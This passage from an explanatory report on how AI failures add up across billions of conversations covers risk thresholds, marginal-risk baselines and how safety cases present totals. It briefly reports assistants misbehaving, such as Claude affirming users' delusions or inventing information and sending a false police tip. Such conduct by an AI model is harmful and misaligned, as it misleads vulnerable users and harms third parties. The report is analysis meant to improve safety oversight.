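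The totals are also far more than human reviewers can check. Spending five minutes on each of the 1.2 million users would take about 2,500 full-time staff. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that goes through millions of messages and cannot keep up.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study by Anthropic researchers, came closer to measuring failures. It used AI models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025, looking for those that could leave users with false beliefs or in which Claude made moral judgments or personal decisions for them. The most common severe category was "reality distortion potential", in which Claude confirmed delusional beliefs or made up information. For example, it told users that ordinary technical glitches proved someone was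 persecuting them.

That category covered 0.076% of conversations. Sharma and colleagues calculated that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day, the same traffic as in the running example, would have about 76,000 such conversations daily. The table applies the same multiplication to the study's other rates.

| What the researchers counted | Share of conversations | Per 100 million conversations |
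|---|---|---|
| Severe user vulnerability, such as an acute crisis | about 0.3% | 300,000 |
| Severe potential for distorted beliefs | 0.076% | 76,000 |
| Signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief | 0.048% | 48,000 |
| Signs that a user had acted against their own values | 0.018% | 18,000 |

The same data could support a headline number of 300,000 or 18,000, depending on the row. Sampling error is small by comparison, since the 95% range for the third row is 45,000 to 52,000. Dividing the third row by the second does not show that 63% of severe cases lead to false beliefs, because the researchers also looked for adopted beliefs in moderate cases.

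The figures in the last two rows are probably too low. Someone who acts on bad advice and regrets it may never return to tell Claude. Users are also bad at noticing this kind of failure. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for harm got a thumbs-up more often than average. A developer who used such ratings to look for harm could therefore miss it, and one who trained a model on them, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, could make it more common.

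The failure rate varied widely by topic. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of harm, compared with less than 1% in software development, which made up around 40% of use. The overall rate can therefore rise without any change to the model if relationships and lifestyle make up a larger share of conversations.

### Distress that the system did not cause

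Large counts can lead people to blame an assistant for problems its users already had. OpenAI points out that emotional distress exists in every society, so any product with hundreds of millions of users will have many who are suicidal. The figure of 1.2 million is the number of people with signs of suicidal planning who use ChatGPT in a week, and it doesn't show whether ChatGPT made them worse, helped them or had no effect.

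To separate these possibilities, a researcher might compare ChatGPT's users with a base rate, meaning how common the same signs are among similar people who don't use it. The comparison would have to be extremely precise. If the base rate were 0.14% a week, there would be 80,000 more cases than expected among 800 million users, and if it were 0.16%, there would be 80,000 fewer. The same signs would also be hard to measure with a survey, because people may tell a chatbot what they would never tell an interviewer. Distress may also lead people to use ChatGPT, which would raise the rate among its users even if it helped them.

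A developer can do better by comparing two versions of its own product. If it assigns users at random to the old or new version, the groups should start out equally distressed, and a later difference would come from the update. To have an 80% chance of detecting a statistically significant rise from 0.15% to 0.16%, the developer would need about 2.4 million users in each group, and the largest assistants have far more than that. The test wouldn't show how either version compares with having no assistant, and an update might change what people write without changing how they feel.

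The objection is weaker when the count covers things the system did. Nobody would have sent that false tip to the Philadelphia police if Claude hadn't. The objection partly applies to Sharma and colleagues' figure of 76,000. Many users already held a false belief and might have kept it anyway, but the model still failed by confirming it. A developer can therefore count such failures without a base rate, but needs a comparison to say how many people they harmed.

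### The running example as a range

So far, the running example has given a single total of 10 serious failures a day, or 3,650 a year. The table gives a range instead. It assumes that forecasts of the failure rate could be about three times too high or too low, and that one faulty update a year makes failures ten times as common until the developer fixes it. All the inputs are invented, and the table counts only failures that got past the safeguards and reached the user.

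| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious failure rate per conversation | 1 in 30 million | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 3 million |
| Failures a year in normal operation | 1,220 | 3,650 | 12,200 |
| Days until the developer fixes the faulty update | 2 | 14 | 72 |
| Extra failures from the update | 60 | 1,260 | 21,600 |
| All serious failures | 1,280 | 4,910 | 33,800 |
| Share that lead to an injury | 5% | 20% | 50% |
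| Injuries | 64 | 980 | 16,900 |
| Share that would have happened anyway | 50% | 25% | 0% |
| Injuries the assistant causes | 32 | 740 | 16,900 |

The extremes are unlikely, because all the inputs would have to be at their lowest values or all at their highest. If the inputs vary independently, a rough calculation narrows the range to between about 120 and 4,000 injuries a year.

The wide range still helps the developer decide what to work on. In the high column, the faulty update accounts for almost two thirds of all failures. Fixing it in two days instead of 72 would cut injuries from 16,900 to about 6,400, even if the model's ordinary failure rate did not improve.

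## Deciding whether the total is acceptable

A company needs more than an estimate of between 120 and 4,000 injuries a year to decide whether to release the assistant that causes them. The assistant also holds 36.5 billion conversations a year, and most of its users presumably gain something from them. Whoever decides has to weigh the injuries against those gains and against what it would take to prevent the injuries.

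### If benefits grow as fast as harms

Suppose each conversation brings an average benefit b, and a serious failure, which happens with chance p, does harm worth h. Over n conversations,

net benefit = n × (b − p × h)

Changing the number of conversations changes benefit and harm in the same proportion, so it can't turn a net gain into a net loss. If a serious failure does $500,000 of harm and happens once in 10 million conversations, the average harm is 5 cents per conversation. If the average conversation is worth 10 cents to the user, the running example produces $3.65 billion of benefit and about $1.8 billion of harm a year. An assistant with a thousandth of the traffic would produce a thousandth of each. Anyone who would accept the smaller assistant therefore seems to have no reason to object to the larger one, whose 3,650 failures a year are mostly a result of how much it is used.

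This is a good reply to people who judge an assistant by its total alone, but it compares the assistant only with having no assistant, and it relies on averages. Suppose again that all the serious failures occur in the 1 in 1,000 conversations about medicine doses. The harm then averages $50 in each of those conversations and is zero in the rest. The assistant could be well worth having overall even if its advice on doses does more harm than good.

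Harms and benefits are also hard to put in dollars. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, describe how maritime regulators worked out how much benefit to society outweighs the risk of one death. The regulators took the ratio from aviation, which has good statistics and an excellent safety record, and used company revenue to measure benefit. Revenue would be a poor measure for AI because it may leave out gains such as scientific advances. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, add that cost-benefit analysis is poorly suited to AI, which involves high uncertainty and harms that nobody can quantify.

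### When the number of conversations changes the answer

The formula assumes that each failure does the same amount of harm regardless of how many others occur. Correlated failures can break this assumption. If an assistant wrongly tells one customer that a bank is about to collapse, that customer may move some savings. If it tells a million customers on the same morning, their withdrawals may cause the collapse. In such cases, doubling the number of users could more than double the harm.

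A catastrophe is different because it may also end the benefits. Society can weigh an ordinary injury against the gains from 10 million other conversations because those gains continue, but it can't do that after a disaster from which it never recovers. If the chance of such a disaster were 1 in 10 billion per conversation, a trial of 10 million conversations would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing it, and a year of the running example would have a 97% chance. Someone could reasonably accept the trial and refuse the full release.

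The people harmed may also gain nothing from the assistant. If it helps a user make a poison, the victim never agreed to the risk and is not compensated by the convenience of millions of other users. This objection also applies to assistants with few users, but growth adds more victims. Some existing rules protect particular groups regardless of the overall balance of benefits and harms. Koessler and colleagues note that American oil and gas facilities must meet stricter limits for people in schools, hospitals and prisons.

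Scale also matters because some safeguards cost the same however many people use the product. Suppose pharmacists could build and maintain dose checks for $20 million a year, and these checks would prevent half of all serious failures. The table shows the cost per prevented failure at three levels of traffic.

| Conversations a day | Serious failures a year | Failures prevented | Cost per failure prevented | Worth it at $500,000 per failure? |
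|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 36.5 | about 18 | $1.1 million | No |
| 2.2 million | 80 | 40 | $500,000 | Break-even |
| 100 million | 3,650 | 1,825 | $11,000 | Yes |

A company with 1 million conversations a day could reasonably skip the checks. If the company in the running example skipped them, it would save $20 million but allow about $900 million of avoidable harm. Its failure rate would still be no higher than the small company's, and its assistant would still do more good than harm. Volume matters much less for safeguards whose cost grows with use, such as the monitoring that adds about 20% to OpenAI's computing costs.

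### How other industries set limits

Regulators of dangerous industries often set separate limits on the risk to an individual and the risk to society. According to Koessler and colleagues, an individual limit usually caps one person's chance of death, while a societal limit caps the chance that a single event kills a group of people.

American aviation sets a limit for each type of failure. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US aviation regulator, the FAA, applies these limits to "failure conditions", the states of an aircraft that result from one or more faults. Any condition that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should have an average probability of around one in a billion or less per flight hour. Conditions that could seriously injure or kill a small number of passengers may be about a hundred times as likely.

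The one-in-a-billion limit applies to each condition separately, so the risk for the whole aircraft is higher. The International Federation of Airworthiness derives the number from a target of less than one accident per 10 million flight hours from all the aircraft's systems. If a large aircraft has about 100 conditions that could cause a fatal accident, each may contribute only a hundredth of that, or one accident per billion flight hours. An AI developer that set a limit of 1 in 10 million for each of 100 kinds of failure would be accepting 1 in 100,000 overall.

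British nuclear regulation has limits for both individuals and groups. *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), a consultation draft from the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), treats a yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000 as unacceptable for a member of the public and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Koessler and colleagues give the same numbers per plant-year, but the draft applies them to one person's risk per year. It has a separate limit for accidents that kill 100 people or more.

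| Limit | Level | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| US aviation, failures that prevent safe flight and landing | 1 in 1 billion | Each failure condition, per flight hour |
| UK nuclear, one member of the public | Unacceptable above 1 in 10,000, broadly acceptable below 1 in 1 million | One person's risk of death, per year |
| UK nuclear, 100 or more deaths | Unacceptable above 1 in 100,000, broadly acceptable below 1 in 10 million | All such accidents at one site, per year |

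The British levels guide inspectors and are not legal limits. The law requires operators to reduce risks "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). An operator usually has to keep adding safety measures until the cost of adding another would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. A company that had to follow this principle could hardly refuse to spend $11,000 to prevent a $500,000 failure.

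An AI system can meet both British limits and still cause many deaths if they happen in separate events. Suppose 20% of the serious failures in the running example cause an injury and 1 injury in 100 is fatal. The assistant would then cause about seven deaths a year. Each of its 10 million heavy users would have a yearly risk of death of about 1 in 1.4 million, which is below the level the regulator considers broadly acceptable, and no single event would kill 100 people. With a billion such users, the assistant would cause about 730 deaths a year and still meet both limits.

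### Limits that tighten as exposure grows

The British limit on large accidents is stricter in practice for reactors with more people living nearby. A release of radiation that would kill 20 people in a remote area might kill 200 near a city, so an operator near a city would have to make that release much less likely. How strict the limit is depends on how many people one accident could kill, not on how many separate accidents happen across the country.

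American aviation comes closer to limiting a total. The FAA also states its strictest standard in words, requiring that a failure not be expected to happen "during the total operational life of all airplanes of a given type". Suppose 1,000 aircraft of one type each fly 60,000 hours. At one in a billion per hour, the expected number of such failures is 0.06 for each condition. With 10,000 aircraft it is 0.6, and the chance of at least one is 45%, so the manufacturer could no longer say that it didn't expect the failure to happen. Unlike the numerical standard, the verbal one therefore gets stricter as the fleet grows.

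A limit on each company's total can also have perverse effects. If each AI company were allowed at most 1,000 serious failures a year, ten companies could cause 10,000 in total, while a single company handling the same traffic could cause only 1,000. The rule would penalize companies for having more users and give them a reason to break up their services. A regulator could avoid this by setting a limit for the whole industry and dividing it according to each company's traffic.

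Other industries don't agree on how strict such limits should be. In one survey that Koessler and colleagues cite, the acceptable yearly chance of an event that kills 1,000 people ranged from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion. Most regulators seem to have copied limits from elsewhere, and few have done a systematic cost-benefit analysis. AI companies and regulators can use the distinction between individual and societal risk, but there is no agreed limit for them to adopt.

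### Risk thresholds for AI

A risk threshold is a stated limit on the likelihood and severity of harm that a decision maker will accept. For example, it might limit how much a new AI system may increase the chance that cybercriminals cause a certain amount of damage. Most AI companies use capability thresholds, which are easier to test but less informative about how much harm will follow.

Koessler and colleagues argue that risk thresholds let a company express different dangers in the same unit, such as expected deaths, and spend its safety budget where it prevents the most harm. They also argue that a company that sets the limit in advance will find it harder to look at a finished estimate and then decide that the result is acceptable. A regulator that sets a limit on harm can also leave companies to find better and cheaper ways to prevent it.

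The main argument against risk thresholds is that estimates of the risk from advanced AI are unreliable, because there have been few incidents to learn from and some dangers may be unknown. AI also has so many uses that nobody can foresee all the consequences, and the developer may not be responsible for every one. A strict threshold gives companies a reason to produce low estimates, though regulators could check them or require separate experts to assess each step on the way to harm. Setting a threshold also requires somebody to decide how much a life is worth and how cautious to be, but companies already make such judgments implicitly whenever they release a model.

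Koessler and colleagues conclude that risk thresholds should inform decisions without determining them. A company would decide how much harm is acceptable, then work out which capabilities would lead to more harm than that, and use those capabilities as its day-to-day triggers for stronger safeguards.

Unreliable estimates are a weaker objection to risk thresholds when failures are common. OpenAI's forecasts for ChatGPT were typically within a factor of 1.5 of the real rate, although a few were far off. Yet Koessler and colleagues think thresholds may be especially justified for single events that cause large-scale harm, where estimates are least reliable. A company could start by forecasting common failures and comparing its forecasts with the counts after release. This would help it judge how far to trust its methods before using them on rarer and graver harms, though methods that work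 for common failures might still fail for catastrophes.

A threshold also needs a time period and a scope. Koessler and colleagues suggest that 12 months might suit AI companies, although some harms, such as the development of a biological weapon, could take longer. *CENTRY* (2026), a proposal for AI "risk budgets", defines risk as the expected amount of harm from a system over a stated time. On this definition, the same model becomes riskier when more people use it.

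Ziosi and colleagues found that in developers' frameworks, the criteria for accepting several risks together are "often absent or left implicit". They were writing about combining different kinds of risk, such as cyberattacks and privacy violations, not about adding up failures across conversations, but a company has to do both. If it accepts 10 serious failures a year for each of 20 kinds of failure, it has accepted 200 a year. Their review also leaves open whether one unacceptable risk should make the whole system unacceptable, or whether a company may offset it by reducing other risks.

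### Small increases and a moving baseline

Companies often assess a release's marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds compared with a chosen baseline, instead of the total risk. Marginal risk is easier to measure, and it concerns what the company can change. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, lists heightened marginal risk as one reason to cover a danger in a safety framework in its *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025). The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) applies the same reasoning to models that anyone can download. Such a model adds little risk if it only lets people do what they can already do cheaply with other tools.

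Whether the total is acceptable depends on the baseline. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) compares most risks with a world in which nobody uses language models. A company could instead compare its new model with its previous one or with a competitor's, but these baselines change whenever a new model is released.

Suppose the company in the running example accepts any new model that causes at most 5% more serious failures than the one before. If every model uses the full allowance and traffic stays the same, the yearly total rises from 3,650 to about 3,830 after one release, 5,950 after ten and 9,680 after twenty. Every release meets the rule, but the company would have rejected the second increase if it had compared each model with the first one. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns of this kind of exponential growth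 when existing models serve as the baseline. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* found that developers don't consistently state which baseline they use, so outsiders may not be able to tell whether it has changed.

*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found at least six companies whose frameworks referred to risk relative to competitors' models. OpenAI's 2025 framework, for example, allows it to relax its safeguards if another developer releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection. OpenAI must first judge that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's.

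This reasoning can work for deliberate misuse. A terrorist who already has access to one helpful model may gain little from a second, if they know about the first, can easily use it, and couldn't do more damage with both. But the reasoning doesn't work for accidents. If the company in the running example relaxed its safeguards to match a careless rival's and its failure rate doubled, it would cause another 3,650 serious failures a year without reducing the rival's.

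Williams, Dreksler and colleagues compare the legal position to the case of a worker who worked at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two was enough to cause a fatal disease. Each mine could argue that the worker would have become ill even without it. Some courts would still hold all five liable.

Marginal risk remains useful if the company counts conversations as well as failure rates. Suppose 100 million daily conversations move to the running example's assistant from a rival that fails twice as often. Serious failures fall from 20 a day to 10. If those conversations wouldn't otherwise have happened, failures rise from zero to 10. Both models' failure rates are the same in each case, so the company can't tell whether a release adds or reduces risk without estimating where its users will come from.

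### Working back from a limit to a rate

Once a decision maker has chosen a limit on the total, the required failure rate follows from the exposure:

required rate = limit ÷ number of interactions

Suppose the company decides to accept 10 serious failures a year. At 36.5 billion conversations a year, that allows one failure in every 3.65 billion conversations. The assistant currently fails 365 times as often. Even at the required rate, 10 would only be the average, and the company would have more than 10 failures in about four years out of ten. To have a 95% chance of no more than 10 failures in a year, it would need to bring the average down to about six.

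Testing alone can't show that the assistant meets this limit. By the rule of three, the company would need about 11 billion test conversations without a failure, or 110 days of its entire traffic. At the higher price and the grading error rate assumed earlier, the test would cost about $900 million, and one reviewer would need about 45 years to check the false alarms.

Aircraft makers can't test a new design for billions of hours, so they also rely on analysis. Under the FAA's guidance, a design must not allow a single failure to cause a catastrophe, so the estimated chance of a catastrophe usually depends on how likely several failures are to happen together. The FAA adds that a calculation is generally not enough by itself, because its assumptions are uncertain.

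### What the company can still do

An AI developer can do something similar by adding independent safeguards. If two filters each miss 1 serious failure in 20, and their mistakes are unrelated, both miss only 1 in 400. That would cut the running example's total from 3,650 a year to about nine. But if the second filter misses half of the failures that get past the first, about 91 remain. The company can check for this by testing the filters together on known failures. If the filters catch every one of about 1,100 failures, the 95% upper bound on their joint miss rate is 1 in 365, which is low enough. Collecting that many realistic examples would be difficult, but much easier than running 11 billion conversations. The company would also need good evidence that the model itself fails no more than once in 10 million conversations.

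Restricting volume would be impractical. At the current failure rate, a limit of 10 failures a year allows 100 million conversations, which the assistant handles in one day. Restricting uses is more promising if the failures are concentrated in a few of them. If 90% of failures come from questions about medicine doses, refusing those questions would leave 365 failures a year and affect only 1 conversation in 1,000. But some of the people refused would get worse advice elsewhere, and the company should count that against the benefit.

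The British nuclear regulator's draft also advises operators not to base their safety case on changing how often an activity takes place simply to lower the yearly risk. By analogy, an AI company that restricts access to a dangerous feature meets its yearly limit more easily, but each use is as dangerous as before.

Releasing a model in stages limits the harm if it fails more often than expected. If the company first gives a new model to 1% of its users, about three serious failures should occur in 30 days. If the model turns out to be a hundred times worse than expected, there will be about 300, compared with 30,000 in a full release. Even if users report only 1 failure in 100, the company should receive about three reports, when it would normally expect none. A trial of this size, 30 million conversations, can reveal a large error in the expected failure rate but can't show that the assistant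 meets the limit. Staging also works only if the company can withdraw the model, which it can't do once people have downloaded the weights.

After taking these steps, the company may still expect more than 10 failures a year. It could then adopt a higher limit, such as 400, and publish it with its reasons, the safeguards it rejected as too expensive, and a date for reviewing the decision. Publishing the limit would let users and the families of people who might be harmed object before the release. Koessler and colleagues think regulators are ultimately the most legitimate bodies to set such limits. Ziosi and colleagues point out that in aviation the regulator, not the manufacturer, decides how often catastrophic accidents are acceptable. Until a regulator does this for AI, a company that keeps an official limit of 10 failures a year but releases a model it expects to fail 365 times a year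 has already accepted 365.

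## Presenting aggregate risk in a safety case or release decision

The managers who approve a release usually see only a summary of the risk calculation. The company in the running example could correctly estimate its 3,650 serious failures a year, but managers might still overlook them if the summary gives only a rate of 1 in 10 million. Experiments on seat belts, floods and infections show that the wording of a risk changes how people respond to it. Most of these experiments measured whether people became more cautious, not whether they understood the risk better.

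### One trip or a lifetime of driving

Few American drivers wore seat belts in the 1970s, although most knew that belts prevent injuries. *Accident Probabilities and Seat Belt Usage* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1978) suggested that drivers were judging the risk one trip at a time. It estimated that 1 trip in 3.5 million ended in a death and 1 in 100,000 in a disabling injury. The average American made about 800 car trips a year, or 40,000 over 50 years. Over that many trips, the chance of a fatal accident is about 1%, and the chance of at least one disabling injury is about 33%.

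The researchers gave these numbers to 79 people, most of them students. One group read the risks for a single trip, and the other read the risks for a lifetime of 40,000 trips. In the single-trip group, 10% expected the information to change how often they wore a seat belt, while 39% of the lifetime group expected to wear one more often. Support for a law requiring seat belts or air bags was 54% in the single-trip group and 78% in the lifetime group.

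The study can't show how much of this difference came from the numbers, because the single-trip group also read that wearing a belt was "just not necessary", while the lifetime group read that it was "quite important". Participants also reported only what they expected to do, and they did so immediately after reading the information.

Flood research has found a similar effect. In two studies reported in *The Role of the Affect and Availability Heuristics in Risk Communication*, Keller, Siegrist and Gutscher (2006) found that people saw more danger when they read the risk for a longer period, such as 30 years, than for one year. In a third study, people who had looked at photographs of flooded houses also judged the risk to be higher. The photographs didn't show how likely a flood was, so a rise in perceived danger doesn't prove that people have understood a probability.

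Six online experiments from 2020, with almost 10,000 participants, tested choices instead of opinions. In a typical version, participants started with $95 and decided in each of 15 rounds whether to pay $0.45 for insurance or take a 1% chance of losing $45. One participant in 100 played for real money. Some participants read that the chance of a loss was 1% in one round, and others that it was 26% over 30 rounds.

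In three experiments, the 30-round figure increased the share of people who chose insurance by 12 to 15 percentage points. Among people in flood-prone American counties, the increase was only 6 points, perhaps because 72% bought insurance even when they saw the yearly figure. The effect mostly lasted through all 15 rounds, even for people who never saw a loss.

Two other results suggest being careful about stating risks over long periods. When insurance cost almost three times the average loss, fewer people bought it, but the 30-year figure still increased purchases by about as much as before. The wording therefore made people more cautious even when the insurance was poor value. The length of the period made little difference, as figures for 5, 10, 30 and 200 years all raised purchases by 14 to 17 points.

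A writer could make a risk look more or less alarming by choosing the period over which failures are counted. In the running example, the total is 10 serious failures a day, 3,650 a year or 36,500 a decade. To prevent this, a company can fix the period in advance, use the same period as its limit, and always print the rate per conversation beside the total.

These experiments presented risks to one person or household. Slovic and colleagues noted that public safety officials see the same risk differently because they must consider every driver. Americans made about 163 billion car trips a year, so a 1 in 3.5 million risk of death per trip meant about 47,000 deaths a year. The managers of a popular AI assistant are in a position like the officials', but none of the experiments tested how such people respond to a total.

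### Showing where a total comes from

A large total can seem implausible to someone who hasn't seen how it adds up. *Narrative visualizations* (Fansher, Walls and colleagues, 2025) tested whether showing the steps helps. The researchers surveyed 1,592 Americans the day before Thanksgiving 2020 and analysed the answers of the 532 who planned to eat with people from outside their household.

One group of participants saw a bar chart showing a 40% chance that at least one of ten dinner guests had COVID-19 if 4% of the community was infected. A second group saw a series of charts that built up to the 40% step by step. A third read a sick person's story, and a fourth saw the bar chart with part of the story.

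The bar chart alone lowered people's worry by about 5 points on a 100-point scale, even though it raised their estimates of the risk. The step-by-step charts did not cause this drop, but they did not clearly increase worry either. Four weeks later, the four groups were about equally likely to have changed their Thanksgiving plans.

A second experiment in 2022, with another 1,592 people and a fictional disease, did not reproduce the drop in concern. People who saw the steps rated their understanding about 12 points higher, and their trust in the data about 9 points higher, than people who saw only the final result. A further analysis suggested that the steps increased trust by making people feel that they understood the data.

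But the number they trusted was too high. Adding 4% ten times gives 40%, but if the guests' infections are independent, the chance that at least one is infected is 34%. If some guests live together and tend to catch the disease from one another, the chance is lower still. A clear explanation can increase trust in a wrong number, so someone other than its author needs to check the calculation.

For the running example, the steps take only two lines, one for daily failures and one for yearly failures.

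### Why a list of routes can hide the total

Safety cases often list the separate ways a danger could occur and address each one in turn. This helps engineers find gaps, but it can make the danger seem less likely. The psychologists Karmarkar and Kupor found this effect in 13 experiments. In one, the chance of catching an infection from a flea bite was 58% in every version of the scenario. Some participants read that a single kind of flea caused all the infections. Others read a list of seven kinds, each accounting for about 8 percentage points of the risk, and judged infection to be less likely.

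Ingendahl, Woitzel and Alves (2024), in *Who shows the Unlikelihood Effect*, reanalysed the data and found that most people who read a list gave an answer close to the true total, but a few gave very low answers, which accounted for much of the effect. The team then repeated the flea experiment with 200 people and asked them to explain their judgments. Only 61% of those who had read the list mentioned the 58% total, compared with 84% of the others. The list made no difference among people who mentioned the total. Some of the rest had averaged the seven chances instead of adding them, as had students in Uppsala.

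In the team's tests, adding a pie chart reduced the effect by about two thirds, and having people add up a similar list beforehand removed it. Both remedies worked less well in other scenarios. When people saw a list of 21 routes with a combined chance of 96%, but weren't told the total, they still gave much lower answers than people who were told, even with a pie chart.

Suppose the safety case for the running example lists 20 kinds of dangerous advice, each occurring in 1 of every 200 million conversations. Together they add up to 10 serious failures a day, but each line looks negligible, and a reader who averages the rates instead of adding them would expect only one failure every two days. The developer can make this mistake less likely by stating the total above the list and showing the sum below it. It should also count each failure only once, since a single answer might contain both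 a wrong dose and a dangerous combination of drugs.

### The effect of repeated good news

After release, managers may receive regular reports that nothing has gone wrong. Yechiam, Rakow and Newell (2015), in *Super‐Underweighting of Rare Events with Repeated Descriptive Summaries*, found in three experiments that repeated summaries of past outcomes led people to give rare events even less weight when choosing between safe and risky options. Telling people how rarely a hazard occurs can therefore lead them to take more risks.

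This seems to conflict with the insurance experiments, in which the 30-year figure kept its influence over many rounds, possibly because that figure was a forecast while the summaries described past outcomes. When an event is rare, an accurate summary of the past will usually include no harm.

If the company in the running example checked 100,000 conversations a week, 99% of its weekly reports would contain no serious failures. If the assistant's serious failure rate rose a hundredfold, 37% of the reports would still contain none. Even a full year of clean reports is compatible with up to 58 serious failures a day. Each report should therefore repeat the upper bound and the expected count, so that managers don't assume no failures happened because none were found.

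### What to tell the people who decide

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) considers how to inform executives and regulators who may lack technical training. A safety case might conclude that an AI system "does not pose unacceptable cyber risk". An executive reading this needs to know what "unacceptable" means and how confident to be in the conclusion. The paper suggests defining a risk as unacceptable if the probability of losing a certain amount of money or number of lives exceeds a stated level.

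A developer's confidence in a risk estimate is separate from the risk itself. If a weather forecaster's predictions of sunny days are right 19 times out of 20, people can have 95% confidence in such a forecast. Similarly, a developer might have 95% confidence that its assistant will cause no more than 26 serious failures a day. It could make a stronger claim, such as no more than 10 a day, but with less confidence.

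Barrett and colleagues propose communicating confidence with a diagram that shows a numerical confidence level and ratings for the quality of the evidence, the quality of the argument and the degree of scientific agreement. An evaluator can add a "sentencing statement" explaining why the argument is convincing, which doubts they explored, and what evidence would disprove the claim.

They also recommend describing the chance of harm instead of the chance of safety. Patients may be more willing to take a drug if they hear that 90% of people have no side effects than if they hear that 10% do. The contrast is even greater for rare AI failures. The running example can be described accurately as 99.99999% of conversations without a serious failure or as 10 serious failures a day. The second version isn't neutral either, because it leaves out the other 99,999,990 conversations. "10 serious failures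 in 100 million conversations a day" gives both numbers.

Barrett and colleagues advise developers to test such visuals in randomised trials and to exclude the visuals' designers from the feedback rounds. They do not report testing their own diagram.

Feakins and colleagues describe the risk assessment that should support a safety case. The developer identifies what could cause harm, estimates the probability and severity of that harm, and decides how much risk is acceptable. It removes the danger if possible and otherwise makes the harm less likely or less severe. A "risk owner" then decides whether to accept the remaining risk or spend more on reducing it. A hazard log records the dangers and the work on them until the system goes out of service.

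They also ask whether a model that sometimes pursues the wrong goal becomes a hazard only when it could cause billions of dollars in damage. They leave this open, but the main claim in their worked example is that the system does not lead to "catastrophic impact". A safety case with only that claim could leave out all 3,650 failures in the running example. The developer would need a second claim about accumulated harm, such as that serious failures will stay below a set number a year.

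### A one-page statement

A company could combine these recommendations in a one-page statement for the managers who approve a release. Suppose the company in the running example has tried a new model on 1% of its users for 30 days. An automatic grader checked all 30 million conversations, and reviewers read every conversation it flagged and confirmed three serious failures. The managers must decide whether to give the model to everyone, and they have already set a limit of 400 serious failures a year. The entries below are invented.

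| Field | Entry | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Failure and severity | Advice that would injure a person who followed it; 1 injury in 100 is fatal | Judgment |
| Unit of exposure | One conversation | Judgment |
| Failure rate | 1 in 10 million; 95% upper bound of 1 in 3.9 million | Evidence from the trial, assuming that the grader missed no failures |
| Expected volume | 36.5 billion conversations a year | Evidence for current traffic, judgment for next year's |
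| Expected count | 3,650 a year, or 10 a day; at the upper bound, 9,400 a year, or 26 a day | Calculation from the rate and volume |
| Chance of at least one failure | 99.995% in a day, practically certain in a year | Calculation, assuming independent failures |
| Risk to a heavy user | About 1 in 2,700 a year; at the upper bound, 1 in 1,100 | Calculation for 10 conversations a day, assuming average risk |
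| Dependence | One faulty update a year makes failures ten times as common for 14 days and adds 1,260 | Judgment |
| Injuries caused | About 740 a year, including those from the faulty update; plausible range of 120 to 4,000 | Mostly judgment |
| Comparison baseline | Current model, 12 failures a day; first model released, 15 a day | Evidence from monitoring |
| Benefits | $3.65 billion a year, at 10 cents a conversation | Judgment |
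| Limit | 400 serious failures a year; the new model does not meet it | Judgment |
| Withdrawal trigger | Three user reports of serious failures in three days, or 1 per 100 million conversations | Judgment, assuming that users report 1 failure in 100 |
| Owner and review | Head of product; after six months, or sooner if traffic grows by 20% | Judgment |

The expected count is nine times the limit, so the managers can't approve a full release under their own rule. But if they refuse, the current model stays in place and causes about 4,380 serious failures a year, which is also far above the limit. The trial also doesn't prove that the new model is safer. If it failed as often as the current one, a trial of this size would produce 3.6 failures on average, so the three observed could easily be due to chance.

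The managers therefore need to consider further safeguards. Refusing questions about medicine doses would reduce the expected count to 365 a year, just under the limit, but the upper bound would be about 940. The company should decide before the trial whether the expected count or the upper bound has to meet the limit. Using the upper bound is more cautious and gives the company a reason to run larger trials, because more data usually brings the bound closer to the expected count. The company would also need separate evidence that questions about doses cause 90% of the failures, since three failures are far too few to show where most failures occur.

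The withdrawal trigger would also cause some false alarms. In normal operation the company would expect 0.3 reports in three days, but three or more would arrive by chance in about 0.4% of such periods, so it would withdraw a sound model about once every two years. Requiring more reports would make false alarms rarer but let a real fault run for longer. If the managers consider withdrawal too disruptive for a possible false alarm, they could restrict questions about doses after three reports and withdraw the model after five.

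Several entries that strongly affect the decision, including the limit and the value of the benefits, rest on judgment. The safety team can supply the failure rate, but the managers should take responsibility for deciding how many failures are acceptable. Labelling these entries as judgments makes it harder for managers to treat their own choice as a technical result.

It is unclear whether such a statement would improve decisions, but a company could test this. It could give the statement to half of a group of managers and an ordinary summary of the same release to the other half, then ask everyone how many serious failures to expect and whether the model meets the limit. The test should measure whether the managers answer correctly, not how worried they feel.

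### Signs that a statement hides the total

A statement can be accurate in every line and still leave readers with a false idea of the total. Common signs are:

- It gives a failure rate but no number of conversations.
- It reports that a test found no failures, without the size of the test or an upper bound.
- It gives the failure rate per message and the traffic in conversations, with no way to convert one into the other.
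- It lists the chances of separate routes to a harm and never adds them up.
- It gives the risk to one user but not the number of failures across all users.
- It counts only disasters above a certain size and has no entry for smaller harms.
- It compares the new model only with the latest one, so a series of small increases never shows.

Some of these omissions may be innocent. A company releasing its first product, for instance, may have no reliable traffic forecast, but it can still show the expected count for several levels of use.

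### False precision

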